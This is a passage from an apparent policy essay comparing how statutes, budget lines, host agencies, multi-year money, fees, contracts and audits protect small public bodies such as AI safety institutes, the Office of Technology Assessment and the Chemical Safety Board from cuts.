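Canada, like Britain, has committed money for several years, but its five-year sum comes to about C$10 million a year. Singapore gave the job to a centre that already had funding, so the institute doesn't have to compete for a place in the budget but must share the centre's money with its other work. Japan's government decided in late 2025 to expand its institute towards about 200 people, using the British one as its model. South Korea's law allows for an institute without obliging any minister to keep it, though it does make the institute easier to defend.

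The EU's AI Office is different because it enforces a regulation. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document how they built them, and developers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The act's timetable gave the Commission the power to enforce these duties from August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict or withdraw it from the EU market, and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

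A developer that sells in Europe therefore cannot simply withdraw its cooperation, as it could in Britain. The Commission could reorganise the office by its own decision, but it would still need staff to carry out its duties under the act. However, the office's powers apply mainly to models on the European market, and they do not guarantee the early access to unreleased models that the British institute gets when its relations with developers are good.

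A regulation can be amended, though slowly, and both the European Parliament and the member states have to agree. In November 2025, after complaints from industry, the Commission proposed delaying the act's rules for high-risk uses of AI. The same package would give the AI Office more systems to supervise. The office is funded through the EU's seven-year budget, a longer cycle than Britain's, and the current budget ends in 2027.

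### The network of institutes

Nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The countries were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, which chaired the network. The institutes ran joint tests to see whether they would get the same results from the same model, including in languages other than English, and later tested AI agents together.

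In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also dropping "safety" from this name, and Britain became its coordinator. The narrower name fits what the members can still agree on. Washington wants its own institute to resist foreign regulation, while the EU's office exists partly to enforce regulation on American companies, but both can discuss how to measure a model's hacking ability. The network has no treaty, so a member can stop contributing whenever its government loses interest.

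## What makes an office harder to shrink

NASA's asteroid office, the White House pandemic office and the AI institutes each had some protection against cuts, but not much. Legislators have eight main ways to protect a small office: a founding statute, a separate budget line, a minimum funding or staffing level, a large host agency, multi-year funding, fee income, contracts that support jobs in particular districts, and regular outside audits. Most of these increase the number of people who must agree to a cut, while audits make more people aware of one. None of them stops everyone, so the important difference between them is who can still make a cut alone.

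These protections have faced harder tests at two older American bodies than at the newer offices. Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 but never repealed the law that created it. President Trump has proposed closing the Chemical Safety Board in every budget he has sent to Congress, but the Board is still open.

### A founding statute: the Office of Technology Assessment

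A founding statute stops a president from closing an office alone, but it restrains the legislature that passed it much less. An American agency needs a new appropriation nearly every year, so Congress can end one by leaving it out of a spending bill, without voting on whether to repeal the law that created it.

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to warn its members early about the likely effects of new technologies. Legislators had complained for a decade that they had to trust the executive branch's experts. The new office looked well protected. It belonged to Congress, so no president controlled it. Its governing board had six senators and six House members, split evenly between the parties, and its director could serve up to six years. Its funding grew from $2 million in fiscal year 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, nearly quadrupling after inflation, according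 to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. It produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents.

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994 on a promise of smaller government, ending forty years of Democratic control of the House. The next year they cut all funding for the Office of Technology Assessment except $3.6 million to close it down, and the money stopped after February 1996. The 1972 Act that created the office was still in force when the Congressional Research Service reviewed it in 2020.

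Critics had three main complaints. They thought the office was slow, since some reports took 18 months or more and arrived after Congress had decided. Some Republicans thought it was biased, especially after it published a sceptical study of President Reagan's missile defence plan in the 1980s. Rush Holt, a Democratic congressman, later replied that the technology plainly wouldn't work as claimed, "so they said so". The third complaint, duplication, carried the most weight in 1995. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee that cut the money, conceded that the office had done a good job but argued that other agencies could do the same work. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, written while the office was under threat of closure, pointed out that critics had raised similar concerns before the office existed.

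Representative Amo Houghton proposed a compromise that would have cut 50 of the office's 190 jobs, reduced its budget from $22 million to $15 million and moved what was left into the Congressional Research Service. The Senate Appropriations Committee objected that the merger would badly harm the research service, and the transfer never became law. The bipartisan board did little to help the office because the House did not formally appoint members to it that year, which left only the senators.

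The office was probably easy to close because it served only Congress. It hired many outside experts, but they were scattered, and no industry or region depended on it. Once the majority lost interest, hardly anyone outside Congress had reason to lobby for it.

The surviving statute made the office easier to revive, because Congress could reopen it with an appropriation and new appointments to its two boards. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to do that, but the final law included no money for it.

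### A president who wants the office closed: the Chemical Safety Board

Congress created the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board in the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, but the Board did not start work until 1998. It investigates serious chemical accidents and recommends ways to prevent them. It has just over 40 employees and no enforcement power, though companies tend to follow its advice, according to the Pennsylvania news outlet TribLive. The president appoints its five members to five-year terms with the Senate's consent.

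The Board's statute has protected it from the president as intended. *CSB and the 119th Congress* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2025) explains that Trump cannot disband the Board himself and has to ask Congress to defund it. In his first term, Congress refused every time. The Board was still weakened despite keeping its funding. Trump appointed only one new member in those four years, and the Board built up a backlog of investigations dating as far back as 2016, which it cleared only in December 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts*.

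The 2026 request went further. The White House expected the Board to begin closing during fiscal year 2025, before Congress had voted on closing it, and to pay for the closure from an emergency fund of $844,145, about three weeks of its normal spending (Mondaq's *President's FY 2026 Budget Requests Would Eliminate CSB, Reorganize CPSC*). The House first proposed $8.2 million for the Board. Congress ultimately gave it $14 million, in a package that passed the House 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15 (Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*). Trump signed it on 23 January 2026. Earlier budgets had provided $14.4 million, so at 3 percent inflation the Board lost between 5 and 6 percent of its purchasing power.

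In his 2027 budget, Trump tried for the sixth time to eliminate the Chemical Safety Board. An office that owns a hazard is supposed to ask for money, but in its *Budget Request FY 2027* the Board had to relay the administration's request for $0. On 26 May 2026, a tank holding 900,000 gallons of caustic liquid ruptured at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, killing 11 people, and the Board sent investigators. Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, who represents the district and sits on the House Appropriations Committee, publicly asked the administration to reconsider, as Sherwood (2026) reported in *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster*.

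Eight days after the accident, her committee voted 35 to 27 for a bill that would give the Board $8 million, $6 million less than in 2026. Disasters often bring money, but this one did not bring more from the House committee, at least not that quickly. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not release its version until 12 November, so the Board's 2027 budget was still unsettled six weeks into the fiscal year.

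The White House budget office told Sherwood that the Board should close because it is an unconstitutional independent agency that intrudes on the president's control of the executive branch, and because it duplicates the work of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the workplace safety regulator, OSHA. The Board's staff have answered that no other federal agency investigates chemical disasters. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, also wants to keep the Board, which cannot fine the council's members and whose findings may save them a great deal of money. In September 2026 the Board published its report on an explosion at a Shell plastics plant in Pennsylvania. Inadvertently opened valves had led to about $95 million of damage (gHale, 2026, *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast*), nearly seven times the Board's yearly budget.

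The empty seats are the more serious weakness. By mid-2026 only two of the five members remained, both Biden nominees. If Trump nominates nobody, the Board will eventually have money, staff and a legal mandate but no members to approve its reports.

### Budget lines, minimums and maximums

A separate budget line makes it harder for the host to move an office's money quietly. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* treats any item with a dollar amount in the spending act, or in the committees' reports on it, as a separate "program, project, and activity". Within 45 days after the law passes, each agency must submit a plan showing what it will spend on each item, and it must explain any later request to move money.

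A separate budget line restrains an agency's managers but not Congress. Both of the older bodies had one, and Congress cut the Office of Technology Assessment's funding through its line.

A legal minimum is stronger. *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft spending bill for 2027, would give the International Trade Administration $590 million, of which "not less than" $16.4 million is for enforcing trade rules against China. If that became law, the agency could not lawfully plan to spend any of the $16.4 million on other work. The US AI institute's 2026 wording, "up to" $10 million, was nearly the reverse. But a minimum usually lasts one year, and the next Congress can drop it without explanation.

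Minimum staffing levels are rarer and vaguer. In the 2026 spending laws, Congress told certain agencies to keep "sufficient" staff to carry out their legal duties. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Must Enact Strong Guardrails for 2027 in Spending Bills* (2026) argues that the administration often ignored provisions that had no means of enforcement. The think tank leans left and wants Congress to write tougher rules, but the staffing requirement is weak because it sets no number, which makes it hard to prove that an agency has fallen short.

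Nearly all the staffing numbers in these offices' laws are maximums, because legislators worried that the offices would grow too big and did not guard against their becoming empty. In the Office of Technology Assessment's later years, Congress capped it at 143 employees. The pandemic office's director may hire no more than 25 people, and the Chemical Safety Board may have no more than three career senior executives.

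### A large host, longer money and fees

A host agency gives a small office lawyers, payroll, buildings and some anonymity. Planetary defence is a little over 1 percent of NASA's budget, so a president who wants to cut NASA can save more elsewhere. This protection is weakest against the host's own managers, who got round it when the asteroid office's proposal for more staff stalled. A government can also reorganise the host, as Andy Burnham did when he abolished the British department that housed the AI Security Institute.

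Neither the Office of Technology Assessment nor the Chemical Safety Board was part of a larger agency. The Board is one of about three dozen agencies and entities in the same spending bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2026). No manager above it can quietly cut its budget, but it has to publicly justify its existence every year.

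Money that lasts several years lets an office sign longer contracts and survive a bad budget year. Britain provides it through spending reviews. In the United States, Congress more often lets agencies keep unspent money for longer. In the Senate's draft, $102 million of the trade agency's $590 million would stay available until September 2028. NASA normally has two years to spend its science money, and NIST's laboratory money has usually stayed available until NIST spends it. The Chemical Safety Board's $14 million was available only until 30 September 2026. A later Congress can still cancel unspent money by passing a law, and a British chancellor can reopen a spending settlement without one.

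Fees free an office from the annual budget less than one might expect. Federal officials must normally hand the money they collect to the Treasury, and the Senate's draft has to override that rule to let the trade agency keep $12 million in fees. Drug company fees pay for much of the Food and Drug Administration's work on new medicines, but Congress has to renew that arrangement every five years.

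None of the five offices relies on fees, and it's hard to see how most of them could. Nobody can bill the people an asteroid might hit. AI developers could pay to have their models tested, but while testing is voluntary, a developer that disliked the results could stop paying. Compulsory fees would solve that problem but give the companies much more reason to oppose the institute.

### Contracts and auditors

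Contracts are probably the strongest of the eight devices while the work lasts, because they give members of Congress a local reason to defend a program. But they protect the project more than the office, so NASA's asteroid money is due to fall steeply once the telescope is finished. An agency can also cancel most federal contracts when it no longer wants the work, as long as it covers the contractor's costs.

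Regular outside audits cost little. Auditors tell legislators things that an agency's managers would rather not tell them, and one audit helped create the asteroid office. But auditors can only recommend changes, and the next audit found the office still short of staff. A president can also remove auditors, as Trump did when he dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025.

### When the executive does not spend the money

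President Nixon withheld large amounts of money that Congress had appropriated, and Congress responded with the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. Under the Act, a president who wants to cancel funding must send Congress a special message proposing the cancellation. The executive may then withhold the money for up to 45 days, but must release it if Congress has not passed a law cancelling it by then. The president may also delay spending within a year for a few practical reasons, such as preparing for emergencies, but not because of a policy disagreement.

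The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviews every such message and can sue if the executive keeps the money. It sued under the Act in 1975 over housing money, and the dispute ended when the administration released the funds.

The Act has a gap at the end of the fiscal year. Suppose an office has $2 million left in late August, and the money expires on 30 September. If the president proposes cancelling it on 25 August, the money expires before the 45 days are up, even if Congress does nothing. This is called a pocket rescission. In 2025 Trump used one, the first in nearly 50 years, to block $4.9 billion of foreign aid (Freking 2026, *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*).

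The Supreme Court let him do it. In a brief order, it said the administration had made a sufficient showing that the Act barred the lawsuit, and that harm to the conduct of foreign affairs seemed to outweigh the harm to the people suing. The order was not a final ruling on the merits.

On 25 September 2026 Trump sent Congress a second pocket rescission, this time of $810 million in domestic spending across 11 accounts, including health and education programs. Five days of the fiscal year remained, and the House was away until after the November elections. GAO ruled against it on 29 September. GAO wrote in *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* that the president "may not force the expiration" of money that Congress has enacted and did not cancel. The White House argues that the Act allows the practice because no clause forbids it. GAO's argument is stronger, because the Act's 45-day limit on withholding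 money means little if the president can start the period so late that the money expires first.

*Trump's funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (Roll Call, 2026) judged that GAO's opinion would probably have no practical effect unless GAO went to court. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, dismissed GAO as partisan and noted that Congress had recently tried to cut the agency's budget. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, said he expected the courts to settle the matter.

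Impoundment weakens every protection that depends on Congress. Statutes, budget lines, legal funding minimums and supportive senators all protect an office by getting Congress to provide money, but impoundment happens after Congress has provided it. If the people who lose the money cannot sue under the Impoundment Control Act, as the Supreme Court's order suggests, enforcement depends on GAO. Members who trade votes to save a small office also gain less, because they can't be sure the money will be spent.

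A pocket rescission works only on money that is about to expire, so it threatens the Chemical Safety Board's one-year funding more than NASA's two-year funding. The administration has not needed one against the Board so far, because leaving seats empty was easier.

### Five offices side by side

The table compares the five cases on the eight devices and the four measures of an office's condition. It treats the American and British AI institutes as one case with two versions.

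| | Asteroid office | Pandemic office | AI institutes | Office of Technology Assessment | Chemical Safety Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding statute | No | Yes | No | Yes, never repealed | Yes |
| Budget line | Since 2018 | No | US: a sum in a committee statement. UK: a row in a planning table | Yes | Yes |
| Legal minimum | No | No | No | No | No |
| Large host | NASA | Executive Office of the President | US: NIST. UK: a department, then the Cabinet Office | No | No |
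| Multi-year money | Two years | No | US: no fixed expiry. UK: four-year plan | No | No |
| Fee income | No | No | No | No | No |
| District contracts | Yes | No | No | Scattered | No |
| Outside scrutiny | Audits in 2014 and 2025 | Reports by its own director | Through the host | Board of legislators | Inspector general |
| **Money** | $3.3 million in 2008, $296.7 million in 2024 | About $2 million in 2024 | US: about $10 million a year. UK: £60 million a year, plus £120 million promised | $21.3 million in 1995, then closure | $14 million in 2026 |
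| **Staff** | One full-time civil servant in 2014 and 2025 | 15 to 20, then none, then one | US: no permanent director. UK: over 100 technical staff | Up to 143, then none | Just over 40, with two of five members |
| **Powers** | Little change | Same in law, often nobody to use them | US: mission rewritten. UK: still voluntary | Same in law, nobody to use them | Same |
| **Output** | Large asteroids found rose from 24 to 45 percent | A playbook, then little in public | US: publishing reportedly halted. UK: still publishing | About 750 documents, then none | Still publishing investigations |

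The pandemic office and the Chemical Safety Board are the most useful comparison. Both had statutes, both faced the same hostile president in 2025, and neither had contractors to defend it. The Board kept its staff and nearly all its money, while the pandemic office lost everyone. The main reason is probably that the Board had its own appropriation and permanent employees, whereas the pandemic office had borrowed staff and no dedicated funding. The Board also had members with fixed terms who were still in office, and Congress was used to saving it.

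The Office of Technology Assessment also had a statute and a budget line, but it closed. The obvious difference is that its opponents in 1995 wrote the spending bills, whereas the Board's opponents were in the White House and its supporters controlled the funding.

Almost all the offices in the table have had more trouble with staffing and leadership than with funding. Congress can set a budget quickly, but it cannot hire the staff. Only the British institute has had a large staff and stable leadership for most of its existence.

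### What five cases cannot settle

An office can have or lack each of the eight devices, which allows 256 combinations, and the table shows five. That is too few to separate the effect of a budget line from the effect of a statute, or either from luck. The rows for fee income and a legal minimum are blank for every office, so the cases provide no evidence about those two devices.

The sample is also skewed toward offices that were threatened or closed. People remember the Office of Technology Assessment because it closed, and they write about the Chemical Safety Board because a president keeps trying to close it. Studying hundreds of small offices that nobody threatened would perhaps give a more representative picture.

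Timing causes two further problems. The pandemic office and the AI institutes opened near the peak of public attention, so they might later have lost money or staff anyway. The change of president in January 2025 affected the pandemic office, the US AI institute and the Chemical Safety Board at once. The same White House made the decisions in all three cases, so they are closer to one test of durability than to three.

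The largest gap is that nobody knows what each hazard would have received without its office. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) provides rare evidence, because its work had to go elsewhere after it closed. Congress asked GAO to try a technology assessment in 2001, and GAO produced 16 between 2002 and 2019, fewer than one a year, compared with more than 30 documents a year from OTA. This comparison overstates the difference, since OTA's total includes memoranda and workshop proceedings, and Congress also got advice from the National Academies. Even so, the bodies that supposedly duplicated OTA's work do not seem to have replaced it for a long time. In 2019 GAO set up a science and technology team of 49 analysts and planned to expand it to 140, almost exactly OTA's staff cap.

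### The price of protection

Protecting an office from cuts also makes it harder to correct. For example, once astronomers have found nearly all the dangerous asteroids, funding for the search should fall, and some of that money should go to ways of deflecting them. A guaranteed minimum for telescopes would slow this shift, and the observatories that depended on it would fight to keep it.

A funding guarantee can also lock in the wrong amount or the wrong use. Britain's four-year funding plan for its AI institute proved too low within a year. An American legal minimum written in 2023 could easily have tied money to tests that later models made useless.

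The White House's constitutional objection to the Chemical Safety Board has some force. Voters chose Trump, but his predecessor appointed the Board's remaining members to fixed terms. If the Board were doing bad work, the president would have few ways to fix it. But the Board makes recommendations to EPA and OSHA, and moving its job into those agencies would leave them to judge the effect of their own rules. For an investigator, some independence from the president and the regulators seems worth the loss of presidential control. The case for independence is weaker for an office like the pandemic one, whose main job is to advise the president and settle disputes between departments, because a president who distrusts such an office will not listen to it.

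An expiry date is one way to force a review. The House bill on the US AI institute would lapse after five years, so Congress would have to revisit the institute to renew its legal basis. But opponents could then end that basis by doing nothing, which is a large advantage when Congress struggles to pass its yearly spending bills on time.

Disclosure rules would leave the president more flexibility. Congress could require the host agency or the White House to tell the appropriations committees within 30 days whenever an office's staff falls below a set number, its director's post becomes vacant, or it stops publishing. The president could still make all of these changes. Someone other than the office's director would need to have the duty to report, or it would lapse when the director left. If such a rule had covered the pandemic office, Congress would have received official notice in early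 2025 that the office was losing its staff, instead of having to learn it from reporters.
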